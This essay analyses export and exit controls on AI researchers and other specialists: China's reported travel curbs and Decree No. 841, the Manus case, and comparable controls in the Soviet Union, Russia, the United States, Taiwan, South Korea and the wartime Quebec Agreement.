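Export controls often fail to stop knowledge from spreading, largely because nobody notices when one person explains something to another. A state that decides who may leave avoids part of this problem, since a border officer only has to check a name against a list. China has increasingly restricted travel by leading AI staff since early 2025, according to news reports, and a published decree now backs the country's export rules with exit bans.

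### Five kinds of restriction

Officials can advise researchers not to travel or require them to report their trips. Employers can hold their passports. Government agencies can require exit approval or impose an exit ban. No published rules specify the consequences for AI staff who ignore the informal measures, so the table's third column gives the likely ones.

| Measure | What it asks of the researcher | If she ignores it | First reported for AI staff |
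|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Avoid certain countries unless the trip is necessary | Trouble with officials, perhaps for her company too | February 2025 |
| Duty to report trips | Tell officials her plans, then whom she met | The same | February 2025 |
| Passport held by employer | Ask the employer before travelling | She can't travel without it | March 2025 |
| Exit approval | Get official permission for each trip | Trouble with officials, who might then ban her from leaving | May 2026 |
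| Exit ban | Stay in China | Border officers turn her back | Early 2026 |

Press reports often conflate these measures. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* credited Bloomberg with reporting that top researchers were surrendering their passports to their employers, and described this as an exit ban in practice. But Bloomberg's article described a requirement to get government approval for travel, and mentioned employers holding passports only in connection with state-owned companies. The difference matters to researchers because an employer can return a passport whenever it likes but can't cancel a ban that a ministry has sent to border officials.

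### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to the Reuters summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting America or its allies unless they had to. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the guidance was not a ban, and that it was issued in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

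Officials reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain them as a bargaining chip. Beijing believes this happened to the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. The worry about detention has nothing to do with know-how, and it lets officials present the advice as protection. The founder of a major AI start-up cancelled an American trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though he may have had other reasons.

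In March 2025, a few weeks after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information that company executives had forbidden some research staff to travel freely. Their article was titled *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. NDTV, relaying the same story, said that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees. Nobody outside seems to know whether the company or the state wanted the restrictions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* called their origin unconfirmed and the number of people affected unclear. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time, so even a rule for all its researchers would have covered few people.

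On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun telling selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed permission to go abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The fuller text in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), lists founders, researchers and executives among them. Officials chose people by how important they judged them to be to the country, not simply by seniority or employer. Before this, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

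China has long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. It now also applies them to staff at private companies, which employ most of the country's leading AI engineers.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to some families. Huang (2026), in *Afraid They'll All Run to the United States?*, a Chinese-language account on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, writes that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The requirement is not a general ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told several specialists about the family rule, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary. Officials reportedly plan to lengthen the list.

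All these reports rest on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the May report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment on it. In 2025 the State Council's press office did not immediately answer questions about the travel advice. Beijing does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied any of the restrictions on private AI staff.

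Some form of travel control almost certainly exists, because three news organisations with their own sources described consistent measures. The rule for families is less certain, since the other accounts of it are based on Bloomberg's. The list could include a few dozen people or many hundreds.

### What Decree No. 841 allows

State Council Decree No. 841, by contrast, is public. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and the government published it on 31 July 2026, effective 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presented it as a way to standardise border procedures, protect travellers' rights and safeguard national security. Most of its 19 articles cover matters such as false visa applications and agencies that help people with travel papers. Article 4 gives three reasons for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving, shown here from the official text.

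| Reason for the ban | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel papers by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the detention ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that harms national security and interests | A national ministry, or the government of the person's home province | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
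| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade and the like, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | No term given |

Under the technology clause, the person must have broken a rule, but the danger only has to be possible. The clause doesn't require a court conviction or a fine first, so the ministry can probably decide for itself whether a breach took place. It also covers breaches of other rules it doesn't name, which Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives as "or other regulations".

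An exit ban with no time limit is hard to justify as a way to protect know-how. A three-year ban would withhold 98% of the know-how's value from foreign rivals if that value halves every six months, and 65% if it halves every two years. The drafters set a three-year maximum for people who harm national security abroad, so they could have set one for technology offences too. An open-ended ban makes more sense if the purpose is to keep the researcher in China for her future ideas as well as for what she knows now.

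Article 6 requires the ministry that decides on a ban to tell the immigration authorities promptly and to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it. But the ministry may withhold this notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar, and a ban imposed for technological security could easily fall under that exception. In that case, border officers tell the traveller only what the ministry has told them to pass on, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport and still not learn the reason.

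Article 3 could also affect people whom no ministry has banned. It lets border officials ask travellers why they are leaving, demand documents and electronic data, and stop anyone who gives a false answer. A researcher who said she was going on holiday but had a London job interview in her calendar would run a serious risk of being stopped.

Employers are also likely to tighten their own rules in response. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies to bring foreign travel into their export-control procedures, with written records and clear limits on what each traveller may discuss. They single out cases such as a core team relocating, an employee joining a foreign competitor, or a company sale that moves technology abroad. They warn that even talking might count as transferring controlled technology. A company that followed this advice would approve its researchers'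 trips itself, without any order from the state.

### Do the reported lists have a legal basis?

Song and Guan read the decree narrowly. In their view, officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of the person's job or employer, and the decree creates no new system of exit approval. By contrast, officials put people on the lists that Bloomberg describes because their work matters, before anyone has accused them of breaking a rule.

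Wu (2026), in *Ever Wider Control*, another Chinese-language article on Newtalk, argues that the decree supplied a legal basis for the tighter restrictions that followed. The timing is consistent with this for the rule on families, which Bloomberg reported two weeks after the decree took effect. But the researchers themselves already needed exit approval by May, before the decree existed. Wu also summarises the technology clause as covering people who may endanger industrial or technological security, leaving out the requirement that they have broken a rule, so Song and Guan's reading fits the text better.

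Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets national ministries stop any citizen from leaving if they decide that the person may endanger national security and interests, even without an earlier offence. A ministry could therefore ban an individual AI researcher from leaving, and could have done so before Decree No. 841. The article does not require people to ask permission for every trip, but a ministry that can refuse an exit can easily persuade people to ask first.

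Secrecy law is another possible basis for restricting travel. People in China who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the state can restrict their travel for a time after they leave the job. These rules would cover a DeepSeek engineer who worked on a classified government project. Officials might try to extend them by treating a company's unpublished methods as state secrets. The rules would not cover the engineer's husband unless he also handled secrets.

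A legal basis is harder to find when an employer keeps passports. Chinese law forbids anyone to withhold another person's passport unlawfully, and a hedge fund has no evident authority to hold one against its owner's wishes. Song and Guan distinguish internal travel approval and passport custody from a formal exit ban. They were discussing public officials, for whom such custody is an established practice, and they treat an official's failure to hand back a passport as generally an internal matter. Staff at a private company would presumably have an even stronger case for travelling without the employer's consent, though few are likely to test it.

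The lists may therefore rest on a mixture of secrecy rules, the threat of an individual ban and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. That leaves the people on them with little protection, because an official's request that they seek permission is not a decision they can appeal. People under a written exit ban can at least see the grounds and appeal.

No use of the technology clause against an AI researcher seems to have become public by early December 2026, but a published power can deter people without any cases. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, says the decree widens the circumstances in which citizens may be kept in the country. In an AFP report, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian called the remit wide and said outsiders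 would know how Beijing applied it only once there were cases. Even then they might not know, because officials may keep some decisions secret and people under a ban have good reason to stay quiet.

The clause may also be hard to use against someone who knows only how to train language models, since China's catalogue of restricted technologies does not seem to name those methods. The commerce ministry could cover them with a temporary control.

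### Manus

The best-documented case involves Manus and began before the decree. Manus is an AI agent that works through tasks, such as reading and ranking job applications, on its own virtual computer. Its developer, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, launched it in March 2025 and soon reported revenue running at $100 million a year.

In May 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and re-incorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move avoided American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and seemed to put Manus beyond the reach of Chinese regulators.

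Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, quotes Meta's announcement that Manus's "exceptional talent" would join its team, so the purchase covered people as well as software. Chinese regulators opened an investigation soon afterwards. During it, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

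Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it did not fight the order. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, Mullick (2026) described a $2 billion buyback by the original investors in *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*. On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again, and that it was legally required to delete some of the data they had created under Meta's ownership, which began on 29 December.

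The ban on the two founders shows that Beijing did not need Decree No. 841 to keep AI entrepreneurs in the country. But it worked only because both founders were in China at the time. An exit ban could not have stopped a colleague who had stayed in Singapore. The ban probably still gave Beijing some leverage over a company based abroad, because a buyer interested in Manus's talent would not want two of its leaders stuck in China. Outsiders cannot tell how much this leverage mattered compared with the order itself. It does not seem to be public whether the two may now travel.

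Undoing the purchase could return the shares and delete the data, but it could not remove what people had learned. Meta cut Manus off from its systems more than five months after the purchase. If the two teams worked closely during that time, Meta's engineers kept whatever Manus's people taught them about building agents. Beijing could prevent further exchange, which may have been its main concern.

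The Manus affair also led to tighter controls on investment. In late April, according to The Next Web, Chinese agencies told AI companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, and several start-ups considered moving their legal home back to the mainland. The affair's link to the travel rules is less clear. Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily connected to Manus, and Huang reports no evidence that the case prompted the rule for families.

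### What the controls keep in China

Exit approval is probably the strongest tool in use for keeping AI researchers away from foreign employers. Unlike a Chinese noncompete, an approval requirement has no reported end date and costs the employer nothing, and a rival cannot buy the researcher out of it. Michigan's best-connected inventors moved to other states after noncompetes became enforceable in Michigan, but a researcher on the Chinese list can't respond by moving abroad without approval.

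Exit approval also leaves researchers free to move between Chinese companies, subject to any noncompete. The American studies suggest that restraining inventors reduces innovation partly because fewer ideas pass between employers. China could in principle avoid that loss at home while still keeping ideas from foreigners. The policy's designers may not have intended this, but for the state it is an advantage over noncompetes.

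Travel controls do much less to stop disclosure. A researcher in Hangzhou can talk to a former classmate in California by video, and officials who want to prevent that have to monitor her communications. DeepSeek also publishes papers about how it built its models and lets anyone download them, so much of what a foreign laboratory could learn from one of its engineers at a conference is already available. The controls protect unpublished knowledge, such as failed experiments and the engineers' judgement, and above all the engineers' future work.

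Nobody has published figures on how many trips officials have refused or how many people would otherwise have emigrated. The Next Web, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. That figure can't show that the travel rules work, because most of the period came before China reportedly began requiring private AI staff to get approval to travel, and American immigration policy and better jobs in other countries could also have contributed.

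### Missed conferences and early departures

Researchers who stay at home also miss what others would have told them. Conference talks usually describe work that will soon be public, but in the conversations afterwards people hear which published methods failed to work and which groups are hiring. A country a few months behind the frontier should usually gain more from these conversations than it gives away. If Chinese laboratories are ahead on some methods, such as getting good results from fewer chips, the balance could be different for researchers who know them. Officials could allow for this by considering each trip separately, but an official who approves a trip that goes wrong will probably get more blame than one who refuses a useful trip.

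The larger cost may come from people who are not yet on the list. Bloomberg's May report suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Suppose a young engineer values the freedom to take a foreign job later at V, and expects to gain G by first spending a few years at a leading Chinese laboratory. If the chance that officials list her during those years is p, and being listed would cost her that freedom completely, she does better to leave now when

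p × V > G.

With V at $2 million and G at $500,000, she should leave if she thinks the chance of being listed is above 25%. These numbers are invented, but the uncertainty has a real effect. Officials have published no criteria and reportedly intend to add names, so she can only guess at p. The more successful she expects to be, the higher her guess will be. The policy gives the most promising engineers the strongest reason to leave before officials notice them.

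An engineer who accepts limits on her own travel may still object to the rule for families, which could keep her child from visiting relatives or studying abroad. Wu reports speculation that officials want to prevent whole families from fleeing, although they might publicly justify the rule on grounds of personal safety. The rule probably makes it harder for a family to leave one member at a time. It also makes promotion into a listed position less attractive.

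Chinese researchers at American laboratories also have to weigh these controls when deciding whether to return. A researcher who goes home to lead a team might become important enough to need permission to leave again, and her spouse and children might need it too. Pay, family ties and national pride still draw many people back, but if returning looks irreversible, some will wait, and China will lose the know-how it most wants to bring in. There is no evidence yet on how many people have changed their plans. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, in an interview with the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

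## Exit controls in other countries and the right to leave

States before China have kept people at home because of what they know. The Soviet Union did so for decades, and in the 1950s the United States held a Chinese rocket scientist for five years. Taiwan and South Korea, both democracies, now check the travel of some people who work on sensitive technology. The older cases have ended, so they show how long people waited to leave and what their knowledge was worth by then.

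### Soviet refusals

A Soviet citizen who wanted to emigrate had to apply to the interior ministry's visa office. Officials could refuse anyone they said knew state secrets, and sometimes refused that person's relatives too. They often did not say when a refusal would end. The people they turned down, many of them Jews who hoped to move to Israel, became known as refuseniks.

Some refuseniks waited far longer than any secret they knew was likely to matter. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to emigrate in 1970 and left in 1987. The mathematician Naum Meiman had worked on secret calculations for the nuclear weapons programme until the mid-1950s. He applied about twenty years later, and officials cited that work to keep him in the country until 1988.

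The Soviet government also refused people for reasons other than secrecy. It let about 51,000 Jews leave in 1979 but fewer than 1,000 in 1986, after relations with Washington had soured, although the secrets they knew had not become more valuable. In 1972 it told graduates who wanted to emigrate to repay the cost of their education, but it stopped collecting the charge the next year under American pressure.

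Refuseniks often lost their jobs soon after applying to emigrate, so their knowledge went out of date faster than their colleagues' did. Physicists in Moscow tried to keep up by holding a weekly seminar in a private flat, which foreign scientists sometimes attended.

A Russian law from August 1996 lets officials restrict travel by people who have had access to top secret or "especially important" information and have signed a contract that allows for this. The restriction can last up to five years from the last day of access, and a government commission can extend it to ten. Counting from the last day of access makes sense because that is when the person's knowledge of the secrets starts to age, but the law doesn't require anyone to assess how quickly a particular secret loses its value.

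### Bartik v. Russia

Arkadiy Bartik challenged the Russian rule at the European Court of Human Rights. According to *Case of Bartik v. Russia* (2006), he joined Raduga, a state agency that designed rocket and space devices, in 1977. He promised secrecy in writing three times. In the 1989 promise, he also acknowledged a ban on foreign travel and agreed not to contact foreigners without permission. He resigned on 20 August 1996.

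Early in 1997 Bartik's father, who lived in Germany, fell ill. Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need to travel abroad, but on Raduga's recommendation the passport office refused to issue one until 2001. He complained to the government commission, which upheld the ban without giving reasons, and then to the Moscow City Court. Officials had asked other design agencies whether some of the information he had used was still sensitive, and had received no answer. A deputy director of Raduga testified that the agency's own documents were still top secret. The court upheld the ban on the basis of that testimony, and Russia's Supreme Court agreed in November 1999.

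The ban expired on 14 August 2001, five years after Bartik handed in his workbooks and the briefcase where he kept secret papers. He received a passport that October and moved to the United States.

Meanwhile Bartik had complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country. A state may restrict that right only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues an aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The judges accepted that Russia met the first two conditions. Bartik objected that he had never signed a contract with a travel clause under the 1996 law, but the judges found enough legal basis in the Soviet and Russian statutes.

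Russia lost because the judges did not think the ban was necessary. They could not see how it protected any secret. It had made sense when the Soviet state censored letters and forbade unsupervised meetings with foreigners, because travel abroad was then one of the few remaining ways to pass on information. By the 1990s, Bartik could have told a foreigner secrets without leaving Russia. The Russian courts had also considered only whether the information was still secret, not whether he needed to stay in the country or whether a milder measure would do. Counting his years at Raduga, he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years.

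The judges were unanimous. They awarded him €3,000 for distress and €1,600 for costs, almost ten years after he had asked to visit his father.

Russia did not change its law. The Court found against it again in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), a case brought by several people whom officials had kept from travelling for years. The Court also asked the Council of Europe's governments to identify what Russia had to do. According to the legal database Lexploria, the Court reasoned that the applicants could have passed on what they knew without going abroad or even meeting anyone. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022, but the Court still rules on earlier events and delivered 156 judgments about Russia in 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). A 2022 Russian law requires the authorities to ignore such rulings.

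The argument in Bartik works very well for specific secrets, which a person can explain over the phone, but less well for know-how. A researcher who wants to build a training team in another country usually has to be there, or at least work for it full time, and a government could argue that keeping her at home prevents that. Bartik only wanted to visit his father, and the judges confined their reasoning to private travel, so the case does not settle whether a state may stop a specialist from emigrating to work for a rival. The government would still have to show why banning that particular job was not enough.

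### Article 12 and the holders of state secrets

The right to leave also appears in Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that covers far more countries than the European protocol. A state may restrict the right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. It may suspend the article in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

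The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted Article 12 in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). Under this interpretation, a restriction on leaving must be capable of achieving its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. The law must set precise criteria, and officials must give reasons. The right to leave covers holidays as well as emigration, and includes getting a passport.

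The committee's example of a restriction that fails these tests is barring someone from leaving "merely" because he or she holds state secrets. Given the word "merely," a government could probably still stop an engineer at the border if it had evidence that she was about to sell a weapon design and no milder way to prevent the sale, but it could not stop everyone who had worked on the design.

The committee has applied this view to individual countries. *Concluding Observations*, a compilation of UN committee findings, includes the committee's criticism of exit limits based on state secrets in Belarus, Hungary, Ukraine, Russia and Lithuania during the 1990s. In 1998 the committee objected that Sudanese agencies were using lists of names, drawn up without legal criteria, to stop people from travelling. It also found that employers in Lebanon who confiscated foreign workers' passports were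 acting against Article 12. The reported Chinese lists, and some Chinese employers' practice of holding passports, would be hard to defend against the same objections.

But China does not have to answer them, because it signed the Covenant in October 1998 and has never ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty should not defeat the treaty's basic purpose, but it does not have to follow each article. However, the Covenant still applies in Hong Kong and Macau, because Britain and Portugal had extended it to them before returning them to China.

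More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including the United States, Britain, Russia and South Korea. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Taiwan cannot join because it has no seat at the United Nations, but its legislature gave the Covenant the force of domestic law in 2009.

Even where Article 12 binds a state, a researcher may have trouble using it. People can complain to the committee only about states that have accepted an extra protocol, which Russia and South Korea have done but the United States and Britain have not. No one can force a state to act on the committee's findings, so in practice the right to leave mainly restrains governments already willing to respect it. American courts do not apply the Covenant directly, and Britain has never ratified the European protocol on which Bartik relied.

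### Qian Xuesen

The best-known American case is that of Qian Xuesen, who had come from China as a student, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the US military on rockets. In June 1950, the month the Korean War began, the government withdrew his security clearance because it believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to do much of his work, he prepared to take his family to China.

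Customs officers seized his papers as he was about to leave. Immigration officials ordered him to stay in the country, then arrested him and held him for about two weeks. The government later decided that it could deport him as a former communist, but also that he could not leave, because an enemy could use his knowledge. For most of the next five years he was under orders not to leave the Los Angeles area and reported regularly to immigration officials. He kept teaching at the California Institute of Technology, but without access to classified work. Officials issued similar orders against more than a hundred other Chinese students and scientists.

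Qian left in September 1955, after the United States and China began talks in Geneva about each other's detained citizens. The Eisenhower administration wanted China to release American prisoners, including airmen captured during the Korean War. It let Qian go home because he was useful in the negotiation, and it is unclear how much weight officials gave to the age of his knowledge.

In China he took charge of a new missile research academy in 1956. The country's first missile, which flew in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. A Chinese design flew successfully in 1964, and in 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

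It is unclear what the five years achieved. Any secret data Qian remembered from before June 1950 was old by 1956, and Soviet advisers gave China missiles to copy, which were probably more useful than anything he could recall. His know-how stayed useful for longer, because he knew how to organise a large rocket programme, which problems to tackle first and how to train engineers, and China had almost nobody else who did. The wait may not have delayed his work much, since China had no missile programme in 1950 and was soon fighting in Korea.

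The detention may also have driven away a scientist the United States could have kept. Before losing his clearance, Qian held a chair at a leading university and had applied for American citizenship. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had argued strongly against letting him go, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

### The American departure rule today

The United States still has a rule that would allow it to do the same thing again. Section 215.3 of title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists eleven categories of foreigners whose departure would harm American interests. One covers any foreigner whose scientific or technical training an enemy, or a potential enemy, might use to defeat the military operations of the United States or its partners. Another covers people who have defence information and seem likely to disclose it. The last covers any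 similar case.

A border officer who has reason to believe that a foreigner fits one of the categories must give her a written order not to leave. The order becomes final after 15 days unless she asks for a hearing. At the hearing she can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. The official who decides the case may rely on confidential evidence that she cannot see. She cannot appeal further within the immigration service, but the State Department can let her leave if it decides that this is in the national interest.

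The technical-knowledge category would cover an AI researcher more easily than the deemed-export rules do. The government would not have to show that she had learned anything secret, broken any rule or meant to help anybody. "Potential enemy" could easily include China. Her know-how alone might be enough, although officials would have to connect it to military use. The rule sets no time limit.

But it covers only foreigners, so a citizen with the same knowledge can leave. Except in extreme urgency, border officers also need instructions from the State Department before they stop a diplomat or a staff member of an international organisation. A blanket order against Chinese AI researchers would conflict with the committee's reading of Article 12, which the United States has ratified.

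There seems to be no public case of the government using the technical-knowledge category against an AI researcher. It would also be an odd tool for a country that depends on foreign talent, because students who feared they could not go home would be less likely to come. Like the Chinese lists, it would give the most promising people a reason to choose another country early.

### Taiwan's three-year rule

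Taiwan's exit control applies only to travel to mainland China. In 2022 its legislature amended the law on relations with the mainland to require people who work on "national core technologies" with government money to get approval before going there. The rule also covers people who left such work, or whose project funding ended, less than three years ago, according to Taiwan News. The regulations that followed include transit through China, according to Hetherington (2022), in *'Core tech' travel limits to start soon*.

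In Taiwan, travelling without approval can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, then about $65,000 to $325,000, Liberty Times Net reports. Taiwan's science council decides what counts as a core technology. Organisations that work on core technologies and get more than half their funding from the government must report to the council and the immigration agency. Passing core-technology secrets to China is a separate offence that carries five to twelve years in prison.

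Taiwan's list of core technologies reached 42 items on 13 February 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). Earlier additions covered space, quantum technology, semiconductors and energy. Taiwan does not seem to have published how many people the rule covers, but the number could be large. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that plans for similar three-year limits at a single state research institute would affect more than 10,000 people.

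A 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times objected that firms might turn down government work to avoid the restriction, since global chip companies need their staff to travel. This seems a serious problem for a rule that depends on who paid for the research. An engineer at a privately funded company may know more than one on a state grant, yet can travel to Shanghai without approval.

The Taiwanese rule is much milder than Chinese exit approval. Someone refused permission can still take a job in Tokyo or California, and knows when the restriction will end. But the rule is easy to get around, because a Chinese company can meet the researcher in Singapore or hire them to work remotely. A rich employer could cover even the maximum fine by adding a small amount to the signing bonus.

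Taiwan's government has proposed going further. Under draft amendments from December 2025, requests by legislators and holders of state secrets would go to a committee of several agencies (Taipei Times, 2025). Lower-ranking civil servants outside classified work would need approval from their own agencies.

### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea relies on contracts and records. Under its *Act on Special Measures* (2022), the industry ministry lists strategic technologies, and a company that has one can ask the ministry to designate its key employees as specialists. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures* (2022) requires the company to give reasons for each designation and say how long it should last.

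The company may then sign a contract with the specialist that bars her from moving to the same kind of business abroad for a set time. This amounts to a noncompete that applies only to foreign employers. The contract follows a standard form that the industry ministry agrees with the labour ministry, and it can include disciplinary measures for a breach. In return, the contract can promise allowances, welfare benefits and career support, and the government can pay part of the cost of keeping specialists in the country.

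The article on specialists lets the company ask the government for their immigration records if they consent, if there is a serious concern that the technology will leak abroad, or if there is good reason to suspect that they have broken the contract. It does not let anyone stop them at the airport. Access to the records at least addresses the main weakness of trade-secret law, which is that employers find out too late, because an employer who learns that a former chip designer has left the country can go to court sooner. But the records show only that she travelled, not what she said.

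The tracking was controversial before it started. The Asia Business Daily's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales* reported that in December 2021 the government planned a database of key staff, beginning with people who agreed to be in it. KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* describes the privacy objections that followed. People in the industry told KED Global that the government should instead watch the foreign companies that poach staff.

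The ministry designated 17 technologies in 2023 and two more in 2025, in robotics and defence, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The first group covered semiconductors, displays, batteries and biotechnology. None of them seems to be a method of training AI models. The number of designated specialists does not appear to be public. Someone who leaks a strategic technology for use abroad faces at least five years in prison, but that penalty does not apply to leaving.

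A case under ordinary contract law suggests how slowly such a restraint can work. A chip designer left the memory maker SK hynix in July 2022 with a two-year noncompete and joined its American competitor Micron. In February 2024 a Seoul court barred him from Micron until the two years ended, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of a breach. By then 19 of the 24 months had passed, and know-how that halves in value every six months would have lost about 89% of its value.

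### How stale the knowledge was

The table applies the shelf-life formula to these waits, using three assumed shelf lives. One is five years, because rocket design probably ages much more slowly than AI training methods.

| Wait | Value left if it halves every 6 months | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's rule, 3 years | 2% | 35% | 66% |
| Qian and Bartik, about 5 years | 0.1% | 18% | 50% |
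| Russian maximum, 10 years | Under 0.1% | 3% | 25% |
| Slepak, 17 years | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | 9% |

All these waits would be much longer than necessary to protect training methods. After three years, nearly all of a researcher's specific knowledge would be worthless to a rival, so the last two years of a five-year ban would protect almost nothing. Knowledge of rockets, by contrast, may have kept half its value after a five-year wait.

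Bartik's knowledge was probably older than the table implies, because he said he had seen almost no classified information since 1989. Nobody in the Russian proceedings checked this. The judges relied on the documents' classification, but an agency has little reason to declassify old papers, so a document can stay top secret long after anyone would pay for what a former employee remembers of it.

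Qian's case is the only one here with a public record of what the person did next, and it is not very encouraging for a government that hopes to wait until someone is harmless. The secrets he knew went out of date, but his judgement was still good enough for him to lead a national programme. An AI researcher who spent five years away from frontier work would lose more, because the field moves faster and she would have missed several generations of tools. She would still know how to run a large research team, and if she left as angry as Qian did, she might use that skill for whoever would take her.

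## How past joint projects bound their scientists

A joint project can't rely on exit bans, because most of its staff are supposed to go home afterward. Governments that ran secret projects together in the past relied on promises made by the governments themselves or by the scientists.

### The Quebec Agreement and the French scientists

By 1943 Britain's atomic bomb research, code-named Tube Alloys, needed American money and factories. On 19 August, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool the two countries' work. The third clause of their *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred either government from giving third parties any information about Tube Alloys without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle questions about the agreement, subject to their governments' control.

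The clause bound two governments and did not mention scientists. It had no penalty and no end date. Each government had to make its own staff comply, and some of Britain's staff were not British.

Canada's National Research Council set up the Montreal Laboratory in late 1942 to continue Tube Alloys research. The Nuclear Museum names five French scientists who worked there: Hans von Halban, Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron. Halban and Kowarski had fled to England in 1940 with France's entire stock of heavy water, which some reactors need to slow neutrons.

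Halban owed loyalty to France before he owed secrecy to Britain. In 1939 his team in Paris, led by Frédéric Joliot, had patented ways to control energy from uranium and assigned the patents to a French state agency. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir that Joliot had asked Halban to get the best possible terms for France, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025). Halban's son says much the same in *Philippe Halban's Interview*, recorded by Voices of the Manhattan Project.

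The two duties conflicted in late 1944, when Halban visited Joliot in newly liberated Paris. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of Tube Alloys, supported the trip on the understanding that Halban would give Joliot only a bare outline of the work. Groves's agents questioned Halban when he returned to London, and Groves concluded that Halban had disclosed vital American findings. Halban denied giving away any secrets.

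In February 1945 Joliot told Anderson that France would have to turn to Russia if the United States and Britain never admitted it to full collaboration. Groves believed that Halban's disclosures had given France this bargaining power. The disclosures may have helped, but Joliot had led some of the earliest work on nuclear chain reactions and could have made the same threat without them.

Joliot had the opposite complaint about Halban, that he had told the British and Americans too much. Halban's son rejects this, saying that the Americans and the Anglo-French team did not communicate at all. That goes too far, because according to a thesis summary, Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, Halban had visited American laboratories, although the Americans had then cut the French off from the most important work in Chicago.

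Halban lost his place in the project and could not leave North America for about a year. The Allies could do this only because he had returned there. He later worked at Oxford, and in 1954 the French prime minister invited him to direct construction of a nuclear laboratory at Saclay, according to the Nuclear Museum.

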